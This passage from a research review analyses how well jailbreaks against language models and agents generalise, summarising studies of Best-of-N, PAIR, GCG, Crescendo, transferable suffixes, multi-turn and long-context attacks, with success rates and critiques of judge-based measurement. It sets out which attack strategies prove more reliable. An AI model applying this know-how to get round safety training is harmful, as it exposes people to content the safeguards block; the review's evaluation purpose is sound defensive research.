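If the missing signal is the real problem, results should differ more between columns than between rows. The available tests vary the harmful request but keep the context fixed, so they apply here only by analogy.

A machine search on a single case can produce a narrow result, but it can also produce one that works on many other cases. Hsu and colleagues say that an earlier method, which optimised a new prompt for each request, does not generalise to unseen data. In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) ran a separate search for each of 50 requests, producing 50 suffixes (strings added to the end of a request), and then tried every suffix on all 50 requests. Fewer than 10% of the suffixes carried over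 widely. On Llama 2, suffixes succeeded on 34% of the requests they had been made for, but the best single suffix succeeded on 88% of the whole set. On the more resistant Llama 3, these figures were 2% and 18%.

So a search aimed at one request sometimes produced a suffix that worked on many, and Huang and colleagues identified these by scoring every suffix on the whole set. Their best suffix therefore belongs partly in the right-hand column. They also used the same 50 requests to choose that suffix and to measure its success rate, which inflates the 88%. In later experiments with an improved objective, they tested a suffix on a separate benchmark, where it succeeded on 73% of requests to GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024.

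The average suffix did better over all 50 requests than on the request it was made for, the opposite of ordinary overfitting. Huang and colleagues think the searches stop far from the best solution, so chance strongly influences which suffix they produce. Restarting a search with different random seeds did change how widely its suffix worked. Like hand-tuning, a machine search on one case produces a mixture of narrow and general inputs without identifying which are which.

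Scoring an attack on many cases does not guarantee that it will work on new ones either. *AdvPrompter* trains a language model on many requests to write a fresh suffix for each. When Hsu and colleagues ran it against Llama 3 8B with one attempt per request, it succeeded on 18.6% of the training requests and 4.8% of new ones. Their own method, tested on Llama 2 7B, succeeded about as often on new requests (26.0%) as on training requests (24.4%), but it picks a prompt from a set to suit each request. They got worse results when they looked for a single prompt for all requests, and context generality is closer to this harder problem.

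The remaining combination, a person with an automated test set, is technically feasible. Fifty contexts with four replies each make 200 replies per revision, and thirty revisions make 6,000. Software can send the inputs and judge the results while the person works on the wording. The standard error of the average would be 7 percentage points for a jailbreak like A and 3.5 for one like B. That is precise enough to find substantial improvements, especially if every revision runs in the same contexts. The test set therefore gives the person the signal that hand-tuning otherwise lacks, and the machine's remaining advantage is that it can try far more candidates.

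In practice, researchers also combine hand-written prompts with automated methods. Hsu and colleagues compared three automated methods with different starting prompts, and all three tended to do best with those the researchers had written by hand.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The missing-signal argument supports the claim that hand-tuning has no means of targeting generality. An attacker can still write a jailbreak that generalises without trying to, so the argument does not support the stronger claim that hand-written jailbreaks cannot generalise.

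Timm and colleagues provide good evidence against the strong claim as it applies to generality across requests. One experienced red-teamer specified 500 jailbreaks, each a combination of techniques from a known stock. A program drew another 1,000 combinations at random from the same stock. In July 2026 they tested both sets on leading models. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one of five subject areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

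| Model | Universal jailbreaks among the expert's 500 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 385 (77%) | 63 (6.3%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 231 (46%) | 18 (1.8%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

On the two weaker models, the expert's choices were 12 and 26 times as likely to be universal as random ones. They also tended to work in more subject areas. The expert had not optimised the set for any particular model or area, so this breadth came from general experience.

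The table does not compare people with optimisation, because the random combinations had no objective and Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that search against a live model. The expert also selected techniques from a prepared stock rather than writing and revising a prompt in a chat window. All the tests used a plain chat interface with no agent software, so they do not measure whether a jailbreak works across deployments. Some human-written jailbreaks have worked widely outside the laboratory, while the hand-written baselines in Agent Smith failed. Neither outcome settles the weak claim, which is about what a person writing a jailbreak could aim at.

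The expert's record is some evidence against the weak claim, though. Somebody who has watched hundreds of techniques succeed and fail on many models remembers a rough average, which is a signal about generality even if nobody wrote it down as an objective. But that average is slow to update. A new model may respond differently, and experience with older ones doesn't measure how well the current wording works. Paulus and colleagues warn that manual red-teaming can have blind spots and create a false sense of security, as one would expect from an average over only the cases a person happened to meet.

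The weak claim therefore looks right for a novice working in one chat window but somewhat overstated for an expert. To test this directly, researchers could take wordings that experts and novices had tuned to equal success in one context and compare them in held-out contexts. If the experts' wordings did better, their experience would be providing part of the missing signal.

### Whether plain language generalises better

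An opposing view is that hand-written jailbreaks have the advantage, because optimised inputs are more specific to one case. Huang and colleagues describe this belief about optimised inputs as common. The reasoning is that a plain-language template works through its meaning, which a model can recognise in many settings. A string of apparent nonsense found by a search may instead depend on fine details of one model's calculations, which a different system prompt would disturb.

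*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) gives this view some theoretical support. It argues that jailbreaks transfer between models by exploiting similarities in how the models represent text internally, rather than accidents of a single model's safety training. Transfer was more likely when the jailbreak was strong and the two models' representations were similar. Training one model on another's harmless replies also improved transfer. A weakness stable enough to appear in two different models may well survive a new system prompt in one of them, though this is an inference. The paper also warns that weak judges make transfer look much more common than it is.

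However, an automatic search can also find jailbreaks that are readable and work on other models. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) used one to find readable prompts that describe a persona. Prompts found on GPT-4o-mini also reduced refusals by 70% on GPT-4o and by 50% on a Qwen model. Huang and colleagues found suffixes that worked across requests and models, and some of these were gibberish. If meaning helps a jailbreak to generalise, a search can use it too, by starting from human templates or by restricting itself to readable text.

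It is also unclear whether a jailbreak's meaning helps it work across contexts as much as it may help across models. The system prompt and conversation history have meanings too, and these can conflict with the jailbreak's, as they might in the customer-service agent described earlier.

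## Experiments that repeat the same jailbreak

The simplest experiment on context generality keeps the context fixed. A tester sends one jailbreak to one model many times, with the same system prompt and conversation history, and counts how often it works. This experiment comes first because testers can't attribute a failure to a new system prompt without knowing how often the jailbreak fails under the old one.

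Researchers have published many experiments with repeated runs since 2025, nearly all on small open models. These experiments show that a model's replies to the same harmful input vary a good deal. However, the study that looks most directly at reliability mostly measured variation in its judge.

### A score that requires every verdict

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of the chip company Qualcomm, start *The Great Pretender* from a practical complaint. A jailbreak with a published success rate of 80% may work in only five of ten later attempts. They tested four attack methods:

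- Best-of-N makes many randomly altered copies of a request and stops at the first that works.
- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request after each failure.
- TAP also uses a second model, but explores several lines of rewriting at once.
- Crescendo works up to the request over several turns of conversation.

The targets were five open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Two sizes of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, served as judges. Each attack ran with five random seeds.

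Their score, Consistency for Attack Success (CAS), counts a jailbreak only if the judge returns "harmful" every time it is asked. With r_j equal to 1 if verdict j is "harmful" and 0 otherwise, the score over k verdicts is

$$\mathrm{CAS}(r,k)=\prod_{j=1}^{k} r_j$$

A single "safe" verdict makes the product zero. ASR(k) is the share of jailbreaks that score 1, so ASR(1) is the usual success rate.

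Across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge, the attack success rate (ASR) fell by 12 to 24 percentage points between k = 1 and k = 10. PAIR's ASR fell from 96% to 80%, and Best-of-N's ASR against the 70-billion-parameter model fell the most. The ranking of the attacks did not change.

PAIR's fall to 80% suggests that the judge gave consistent verdicts on most replies and mixed verdicts on a minority. If every reply had the same 96% chance of a "harmful" verdict, only 66% would receive ten in a row. A borderline reply with an 80% chance of a "harmful" verdict would receive ten in a row only 11% of the time.

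### How much of the decline comes from the judge

When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to 0, ASR(10) equalled ASR(1) in every combination. They conclude that the whole decline from ASR(1) to ASR(10) came from the judge's randomness, not from jailbreaks that worked once and then failed.

This is because the judge reads the same reply k times at this stage, and the target model doesn't write a new one. If the model had written ten new replies to each jailbreak, some jailbreaks would almost certainly have failed at least once, and ASR would have fallen even with a perfectly consistent judge. ASR(10) therefore measures how many replies the judge finds clearly harmful, not how often a jailbreak works when somebody sends it again.

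According to the abstract, the attack success rate can drop by up to 30 points when a jailbreak "needs to succeed on more than one attempt". The evaluation results support a narrower claim, that a single verdict from a noisy judge overstates the share of clearly harmful replies by 12 to 24 points in these tests.

Two other tests in the paper come closer to measuring the target model's own randomness. One regenerated the target's replies at different temperatures, which changed ASR by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction. ASR is an average, so it can stay the same while individual jailbreaks become much less reliable, as with jailbreaks A and B earlier. The other test compared attack seeds, and ASR varied by no more than 20 points for most combinations. But a new seed restarts the attack and usually produces a different jailbreak, so the test doesn't repeat a fixed input. It also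 used only ten prompts, so one changed result moved ASR by ten points.

The main results may also rest on few prompts. The confidence intervals in the paper's appendix are calculated for 1,000 prompts, but nearly every percentage in the results is an even number, as would happen with ten prompts and five seeds each. With 50 results, the 95% interval around PAIR's 80% would run from 67% to 89%.

Judge temperature had the largest effect. Raising it from 0 to 1 lowered ASR by 15 to 54 points, and at k = 10 Crescendo's ASR fell from 86% to 32%. The paper's list of contributions describes this effect as inflation of the single-verdict ASR, but the results section reports a decrease. A decrease should be expected under a rule that requires ten unanimous verdicts, because a noisier judge is less likely to give the same verdict ten times.

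Setting the judge's temperature to 0 makes its verdicts repeatable but does not make them accurate. Monteuuis and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Schwinn and colleagues, which found that model judges were on average only slightly better than a coin flip at scoring adversarial attacks. If a judge wrongly finds a jailbreak ten times, CAS will count it as a consistent jailbreak.

### Refusals that flip

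To isolate the target model's randomness, a study needs to sample new replies to the same input and estimate the judge's noise. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) does both, but with plain harmful requests and no jailbreak. Larsen sent 876 requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, at each of four temperatures with five seeds. A judge labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

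Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label across their 20 runs. Many of these flips were between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

When only the seed changed, the average flip rate was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Some of this was judge noise, which Larsen detected using requests that produced five identical replies at temperature 0. Any difference between the labels for those replies had to come from the judge. The labels differed for 1 of 643 such requests with Llama 3.1 8B, but for 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5 7B.

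Llama's rise in flips from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1 therefore probably came almost entirely from the model, unless its replies at higher temperatures were also much harder to judge. The source of Qwen's flips is less clear. If the judge were equally noisy on all 876 requests, it would account for about 51 of the 81 flips at temperature 0, but only a quarter of the roughly 200 flips at temperature 1.

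The flips were concentrated in ambiguous requests. In an exploratory breakdown, 89% of copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies shared a label, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were. Larsen's overall flip rate might therefore be a poor predictor of how often replies flip on requests that models are firmly trained to refuse. A jailbreak could make such a request borderline, but this study cannot show whether it does.

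Monteuuis and colleagues also tested two commercial models at temperature 0, sending each of 20 harmless prompts ten times. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an exact-match rate of 98.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 58.5%. The result confirms that users of commercial models cannot switch the randomness off, although a change of wording is much less serious than a change from refusal to compliance.

### One jailbreak, fifty replies

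In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023), Liu, Deng and colleagues collected 78 human-written jailbreaks from a website and combined each with 40 forbidden questions. They ran every combination five times on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at temperature 1, for a total of 31,200 queries, and assessed the results by hand. They repeated the queries to reduce randomness in the overall results, and concluded that the jailbreaks consistently got past the restrictions. Five runs are too few to establish that a single combination works consistently, and the models are long out of date.

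The 2023 study by Huang's team, described earlier, varied the sampling settings instead. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues point out in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) that the study did not combine these changes with an adversarial attack.

Beyer and colleagues did combine them. They ran five automatic attacks on four open models with 100 harmful requests, saved every intermediate version of each jailbreak, and then sampled replies to those versions at temperature 0.7. The table below shows the share of requests that got a harmful reply after 250 steps of search with Greedy Coordinate Gradient. The last column is calculated from the first, and shows what the share would have been with 50 replies if every jailbreak for that model had the same success rate.

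| Model | One reply | At least one of 50 replies | At least one of 50, if all had equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% | Over 99.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, with deeper safety training | 4% | 52% | 87% |
| Llama 3 8B, with an added defence | 2% | 11% | 64% |

The jump in success rate from one reply to 50 shows that many jailbreaks that fail on the first attempt can succeed on a later one. The gap between the last two columns shows that the chance of success varies greatly between jailbreaks. On Llama 3.1 8B, 21% of the jailbreaks never worked in 50 tries, so the rest must have worked fairly often to produce an average of 37%.

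False positives accumulate over repeated attempts, so they could inflate the 50-reply figures. But even if every success on the defended Llama 3 (bottom row) were a false positive, the judge's error rate there would be only about 0.2% per reply. The judge may have made more errors on the other models' replies, but probably not enough to explain results of 79% and 87%.

The number of replies also changed which model looked safer. Gemma was more resistant than Llama 3.1 with one reply and less resistant with 50.

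Beyer and colleagues also compared later versions of each jailbreak with the first, and found that only Greedy Coordinate Gradient and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently improved them. The other searches seem to have succeeded largely because each step gave them another chance at a harmful reply. One of them, AutoDAN, starts from hand-written templates, which were already so effective on two of the models that the search had little room to improve them. These results complicate the comparison between hand-tuning and automatic search, because finding a jailbreak with a program is weak evidence that the program's objective made the jailbreak reliable.

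With enough repeats, a jailbreak may not be necessary. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), researchers sent 313 plain harmful requests to several models 10,000 times each. They found 6 to 60 times as many requests with at least one harmful reply as when they checked only each model's single most likely reply. The judge's errors matter far more at that scale, because a false-positive rate of 0.1% would make almost every request appear to succeed at least once.

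Nguyen and colleagues scored the repeated plain requests described earlier in three ways. The success rate was half according to their model judge, 100% according to a search for refusal phrases, and about 42% according to an informal review by hand. They leave open whether the extra successes reveal harmful replies that training had made rare or are partly incoherent text that passed the judge. The hand review suggests a large part of the effect is real.

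### Best-of-N as a measurement

Hughes, Price and colleagues introduced Best-of-N in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024). The method generates up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request and takes one reply to each. The request counts as jailbroken if any reply is harmful. The replies can therefore vary because of both the changes to the input and random sampling.

A high score could mean that a few copies work nearly every time, or that every copy works, but rarely. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) separates the number of copies, N, from the number of replies per copy, M, and shows that the usual design, in which M is 1, cannot distinguish these cases. With one reply per copy, the result depends only on the copies' average success rate, not on how success is spread among them. To find out whether a successful copy is reliable, a tester has to send it again.

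The original study found no significant link between the alterations in successful copies and the content of the request. Models shown successful and failed copies could not tell them apart either. Both results would be expected if success were mostly luck in sampling, but Hughes and colleagues judged that residual noise at temperature 0 contributed little compared with the alterations. The details of a copy therefore do seem to matter, even if nobody can describe which ones.

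*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) adds that the attempts in any repeated test have to differ, and that the difference can come only from changes to the input or from randomness in the target or its defences. Sending a fixed jailbreak to a fully deterministic system 100 times is equivalent to sending it once. The paper recommends dividing the number of distinct replies to each request by the number of attempts. In its main tests, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.

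Some researchers try to predict success over many attempts from a small number. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that p varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, a and b. Under that assumption, the expected share of requests that have not yet produced a success after N attempts is

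$$\mathrm{E}[(1-p)^N]=\frac{\Gamma(a+b)\,\Gamma(b+N)}{\Gamma(b)\,\Gamma(a+b+N)}\approx C\,N^{-a}$$

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and C is a constant. If a is 0.5, four times as many attempts will halve the remaining share. According to Monteuuis and colleagues, the method can predict the result of 1,000 attempts from 100. *Escaping Alignment*, however, finds that Best-of-N success rates do not follow a clean power law. If so, such predictions could go wrong over long ranges. The predictions also cover only whether at least one attempt succeeds, which is of little use to someone who needs a jailbreak to work every time.

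### Many attempts or one

As jailbreaks A and B showed, the value of reliability depends on how many chances the attacker gets. For a set of jailbreaks whose success rates p vary, the expected share that succeed at least once in N attempts, and the expected share that succeed in all k attempts, are

$$1-\mathrm{E}[(1-p)^N]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{E}[p^k]$$

As N grows, the expression on the left approaches the share of jailbreaks with any chance of success. As k grows, the one on the right approaches the share that never fail. For one attempt, both equal the average of p.

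An attacker running an open model on private hardware can retry thousands of times and keep the one reply that worked, so a jailbreak that works 2% of the time is good enough. Retrying also takes less computation than searching, with Beyer and colleagues estimating that one step of search takes 35 to 392 times as much as generating one more reply, depending on the attack.

Other attackers have only one chance, because a provider may close an account after a suspicious request, or an agent may read a planted web page once and never return. A jailbreak with a 2% success rate would fail for 49 out of 50 such attackers. If a jailbreak must work at each of ten steps in a task, even a 90% success rate per step gives only a 35% chance of completing the task.

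Most automatic attacks are designed to make a particular compliant reply more likely. Beyer and colleagues also tried an objective that makes the start of the model's reply less predictable, so that rare harmful replies come up more often over many samples. On Llama 3.1 8B, the usual objective succeeded 37% of the time with one reply and 79% with 50. The new objective did worse with one reply (29%) but better with 50 (84%), so it is more useful to an attacker who can retry many times.

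Estimates of how soon a retry will succeed depend on which inputs they include. Larsen calculated a median of two expected attempts before a model fully complied, but only for combinations of request and model that had produced full compliance at least once in 20 runs. These were 454 of the 3,504 combinations, or 13%.

### Selecting for reliability

If an attacker can aim for reliability under repeated sampling, stricter selection while making a jailbreak should improve it. Monteuuis and colleagues tested this in *The Great Pretender* by also using their score to select jailbreaks. Their method sends each candidate k times with different seeds and keeps it only if the judge labels every reply as harmful. Raising k from 1 to 10 at this stage increased the later ASR(10) by 12 to 30 points in every combination tested. Most of the curves became nearly flat, although Best-of-N with the larger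 judge still lost 12 to 14 points over ten verdicts.

This improvement is encouraging for the idea, but the later test again relied on repeated verdicts from the judge. It shows that the selected jailbreaks produced replies that were more clearly harmful, but doesn't show directly that they worked more often on the target. The paper's list of parameters describes the selection rule as a number of consecutive judge labels, which leaves some doubt about whether the target wrote a new reply each time.

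Two papers from October 2026 by the same team include the target's randomness in the objective. Both concern agents, whose runs can diverge at every step, and treat a whole run as one draw from a distribution. *Pair-Aware Optimization* (Xu, Wang et al., 2026) defines the value of an attack string as the expected reward over the agent's possible runs. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this value is the success probability p for one context.

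In the team's other paper, *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) test how many runs of the agent the search should use. They base each revision of the string on one, two or three runs, and stop early only if all of them succeed. They then test the finished string on one new run at temperature 0.7.

| Test set and model | One run per revision | Two runs | Three runs |
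|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful multi-step tasks, Llama 3.1 8B | 56.8% | 63.1% | 75.0% |
| Planted instructions, Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 45% | 49% |
| Planted instructions, Ministral 8B | 30% | 34% | 40% |
| Online shopping, Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0% | 15.0% | 26.7% |
| Online shopping, Ministral 8B | 11.7% | 16.7% | 36.7% |

Success on a new run generally rose with the number of runs the search had seen, which supports the argument that a search improves what it scores. But the shopping percentages come from only 60 tasks, so 5.0% and 26.7% are 3 and 16 successes. Using three runs also takes more computation per revision, and the paper doesn't compare this with a longer one-run search that uses the same amount of computation. Each string had only one final test, so the results estimate average success over the tasks but not how reliable any one string is.

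The baselines may also be unreliable. On the harmful multi-step tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, the two papers report average success rates of 50.6% and 75.0% for the same competing method. The results behind the lower average match another method's in all four categories, so they may be a copying error.

These searches look for jailbreaks that work reliably within a fixed context. *Pair-Aware Optimization* assumes that the attacker cannot change the system prompt or tools, and Monteuuis and colleagues say their score does not cover variation in the system prompt.

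## Experiments that change the system prompt or the conversation

A jailbreak can succeed under one system prompt and mostly fail under another, even when the model stays the same. Zou, Chen and Li (2024), in *Is the System Message Really Important for Jailbreaks in Large Language Models?*, showed this for GPT-3.5 and some open models of the same period. For each of seven models, they used an automatic search to make 300 jailbreaks under each of three conditions: a one-sentence system prompt describing a helpful assistant, a longer one listing content to avoid, and no system prompt. They then sent each set to the same model under the other two conditions. The results for four of the models were:

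| Made under | Tested under | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B chat | Llama 2 13B chat | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | Short prompt | 17% | 31% | 92% | 95% |
| No prompt | Long prompt | 14% | 7% | 33% | 94% |
| Short prompt | No prompt | 81% | 58% | 89% | 96% |
| Short prompt | Long prompt | 38% | 14% | 57% | 97% |
| Long prompt | No prompt | 91% | 36% | 68% | 96% |
| Long prompt | Short prompt | 84% | 34% | 97% | 98% |

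The first row is closest to the situation of somebody who tunes a jailbreak in an empty chat. On GPT-3.5, one bland sentence about being helpful was enough to stop five in six of those jailbreaks. Jailbreaks made under the long prompt did far better when the prompt changed, which suggests that an attacker gains generality by working in a difficult context. Llama 2 7B chat doesn't fit that pattern, though, and Vicuna hardly responded to the system prompt at all. On Llama 2 13B chat, jailbreaks made under the long prompt worked less often with no prompt than with the short one, so adding a system prompt can also help the attacker. (The paper's text attributes those two figures to a different set of jailbreaks, but its table is clear.)

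Some of the decline may be luck, because the test included only jailbreaks that had already succeeded, and Zou and colleagues don't report a second run under the original prompt. Another of their tests helps to separate luck from the effect of the prompt. They reworded each system prompt, keeping its meaning and length about the same, and tried the jailbreaks again. Those made under the short prompt succeeded 69% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 66% on Llama 2 7B chat, and these losses could come from the new wording, luck or both. On Llama 2 13B chat, all 300 still worked, so that model's drop to 57% under the long prompt must be almost entirely an effect of the prompt rather than luck.

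Zou and colleagues also searched for system prompts that block jailbreaks, using 200 jailbreaks to guide the search and 700 others for testing. With the best prompt for each model, none of the 700 succeeded against Llama 2 13B chat and six succeeded against GPT-3.5, but 290 succeeded against Vicuna 13B. They chose the best prompts by their scores on the same 700, which makes the prompts look somewhat more effective than they are. Even so, for several models there was a system prompt under which nearly all of these fixed jailbreaks failed, so the worst-case measure of generality would be close to zero for most of the jailbreaks.

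### What a system prompt shifts

Researchers often avoid this problem by keeping the system prompt constant. *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons* (2025) notes that different system prompts change how well attacks and defences work, so it uses one established prompt per model. This makes its comparisons fairer, but each success rate applies to only one system prompt.

Later studies that change the prompt mostly test prompts written for safety, and these usually help the defender. In *AutoRAN* (2025), a strict safety prompt cut one attack's success rate from 100% to 20% on Qwen3-8B and from 96% to 8% on Claude 3.7, but refusals of harmless requests more than doubled on both models. The defender in that test knew how the attack worked, which few deployers would. *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports smaller effects from a system prompt meant to produce psychologically informed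 refusals. Compliance fell from 59.3% to 46.2% for requests reworded as appeals to logic, and from 49.4% to 42.4% for those using misrepresentation.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, asked whether such prompts make a model better at recognising harmful requests or just more likely to refuse. They wrote 72 system prompts, covering eight priorities (such as answering directly, refusing or asking for clarification) at three levels of detail, with three wordings for each combination. They tested 13 models with every prompt, using the same harmful and harmless requests and no jailbreaks.

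Their analysis uses signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate a person's ability to detect something from their willingness to report it. If H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H)+z(F)\,]$$

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a normal curve. A higher d′ means that refusals distinguish better between harmful and harmless requests. A lower c means that the model refuses more of everything.

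The system prompts mainly changed c, which averaged 0.55 under prompts that favoured answering and 0.30 under prompts that favoured refusing. In all 13 models, c was lower under the prompts that favoured refusing. Changes in d′ were smaller and less consistent. At a typical d′ of 2.4, the shift in c would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%.

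If jailbreaks respond in the same way, a shift of this size would reduce a 50% success rate to 40%, but a 95% success rate only to 92%. A jailbreak that succeeds by a wide margin in one context would then keep working after most ordinary changes of system prompt, even if its author never considered other contexts. This is the most encouraging possibility for hand-tuning, but Zou and colleagues' results on GPT-3.5 don't look like a small, uniform shift, and Gupta and Tanwisuth tested no jailbreaks.

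The evidence on current models is also limited. In the refusal analysis, ten open models answered 850 requests per prompt, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 28 to 30 per prompt. A human rater agreed with the automated labels on 69% of 105 sampled replies from these three models.

### Changing the agent software

Agent software can have a larger effect than the wording of the system prompt. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) compares GPT-4o and GPT-5 agents with and without a step for reasoning about safety and an explicit option to refuse. Neither agent refused any harmful requests without these additions, but both refused more than 90% with them and still completed nearly all harmless tasks. Some of the difference may arise because a model whose software offers no way to refuse has to express a refusal some other way, but a deployer would still see the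 same change in behaviour.

A system prompt can also help the attacker. *APort Vault* (2026) tested payment-handling agents at several difficulty levels. At one level, the system prompt instructed the model to call the payment tool. In 51.6% of the multi-turn runs at that level, the transfer went through on the first turn, before the attacker had to persuade the model.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is the broadest comparison of agent software. It scored 60,112 replies from six leading models, run both directly and inside three kinds of agent software. One kind alternates reasoning with actions, another uses several agents, and the third, called map-reduce, splits a task among workers and combines their answers. The tests covered bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but not jailbreaks.

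Averaged over all models and tests, the first two kinds of software changed safety scores by less than one percentage point, while map-reduce lowered them by 7.3 points. Some individual models' scores changed much more. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

This happened because many of the questions were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it passed the question to its workers. A fixed jailbreak could lose text in the same way if software split it up or summarised it before the model read it. The same input may therefore reach the model as different text in different products.

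### Histories an attacker builds and histories an attacker finds

Experiments on conversation history test context generality only when the history exists before the jailbreak is sent, like the dozens of requests and corrections in a long coding session. The attacker can't choose this history and may not be able to see it. In other experiments, the attacker writes the earlier messages to prepare the model for the harmful request. That history is part of the attack, so in the notation p(x; s, h) it belongs to x.

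Histories that attackers build can be very effective. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) uses a simulated user who keeps pursuing a harmful aim after a refusal. Nearly all of the models' replies were safe at the start, but only about 45% were safe by the eleventh level of the conversation. The latest message alone could not explain this decline, because it continued even as a safety classifier rated more of the user's messages harmless. The pattern held for every model, seed and prompt tested. This is good evidence that history affects refusals, but it comes from histories the attacker built, and an attacker who takes over someone else's conversation about a late parcel has not prepared the history in this way.

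In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) used long passages of harmless, related text instead of persuasion. They tested 80 harmful requests on four models, first alone and then with the added text. The attack success rate rose from 23.7% to 58.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 23.7% to 42.5% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 23% to 29% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. On Mistral 7B it fell from 58% to 54.5%, apparently because the model lost track of the task, even though it refused less often.

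Two details count against concluding that long sessions make agents easier to jailbreak. Jailbreaks succeeded most often when the request was at the beginning of the text and considerably less often when it was at the end, which is where a jailbreak late in a session would be. Text unrelated to the request also had much less effect than text on the same subject. An attacker who builds the context can put the request first and fill the rest with related text, but an existing history will rarely meet either condition.

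### Contexts the attacker did not choose

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of an existing conversation history in *When Refusals Fail*. They gave agents harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a set of tests for models that use tools, and padded the input with up to 200,000 tokens. The padding was random tokens, fiction, encyclopaedia articles related to the task or descriptions of other tasks.

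Adding random padding after the task raised refusal rates in some models and lowered them in others. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens of it. Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% without padding, and its rate fell with padding to about 40% according to the paper's results section, or about 10% according to the abstract. GPT-5 refused most tasks at every length tested. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less with moderate padding and then more as the input approached its maximum length.

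Fewer refusals did not necessarily help the attacker. Grok's ability to complete both harmless and harmful tasks collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals. Researchers studying jailbreaks in long sessions would have to measure whether the model can still do harmless tasks in them, or they might mistake general confusion for resistance.

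Even this experiment differs from a real conversation, because the padding was one block of text, not an exchange of messages. The tasks also carried no jailbreak. Hadeliya and colleagues also put the padding before the task, which they describe as simulating past interactions. Task performance then declined more slowly, but their main results on refusals come from padding placed after the task.

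*LongSafety* (2025) tested 200 instructions with contexts of different lengths. Safety rates for the Llama 3.1 models fell steadily as the context grew. For GPT-4o, they dropped sharply with the first 500 words and then changed very little, so having any context seems to have mattered more than its length. The researchers kept the paragraphs most relevant to each safety issue, so the contexts were not typical conversation histories.

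*ALTSTEER* (2026) provides the best example of a harmless earlier turn, in a small test that places one innocent question on a related subject, with the model's answer, before each harmful request. An internal signal associated with refusal was active for 93.0% of requests without the extra exchange and 89.5% with it. The drop is modest, but the test measured the signal rather than actual refusals, and one exchange is weak evidence of how a history of several hours would affect the model.

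The effect of conversation history depends on the model, and the clearest gains for attackers come from histories designed to produce them. These results don't support a general rule that history helps attackers.

### One turn or several

Another group of studies compares a harmful request in one message with the same request spread over several. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, varied only how the request was divided into messages. They labelled 382 cases by hand across eight models, all now old. The single-message version succeeded 21.0% of the time and the divided version 24.1%.

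Although these averages were similar, many attacks worked in only one format. On Claude 3 Opus, this was true of half of the successful attacks, with 41.7% working only when divided across messages and 8.3% only in a single message. On GPT-3.5, the imbalance was reversed, and no attack worked only when divided.

Random sampling could produce much of this disagreement. Gibbs and colleagues ran each version once and acknowledge that chance could affect the size of the difference. If the format had no effect and every attack had a 22% chance of success, about 88% of the attacks that worked in at least one of two runs would work in only one. The lopsided split on Claude 3 Opus is better evidence of a real difference, but the percentages are consistent with as few as 12 successful attacks, divided 10 to 2.

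Studies that don't keep the content identical disagree about whether single-turn or multi-turn jailbreaks work better. *MultiBreak* (2026) starts from the same harmful aims and finds more success over several turns, with gains of up to 44.8% in five categories. Those categories were picked because single prompts had done worst in them, which exaggerates the gain. *M2S* (2025) condenses multi-turn jailbreaks into one prompt and finds that success often stays the same or rises. In *APort Vault*, nearly all of the multi-turn advantage comes from one category of attack, which succeeded once in 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 times in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. Success rates in most other categories barely changed.

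### The Cisco comparison

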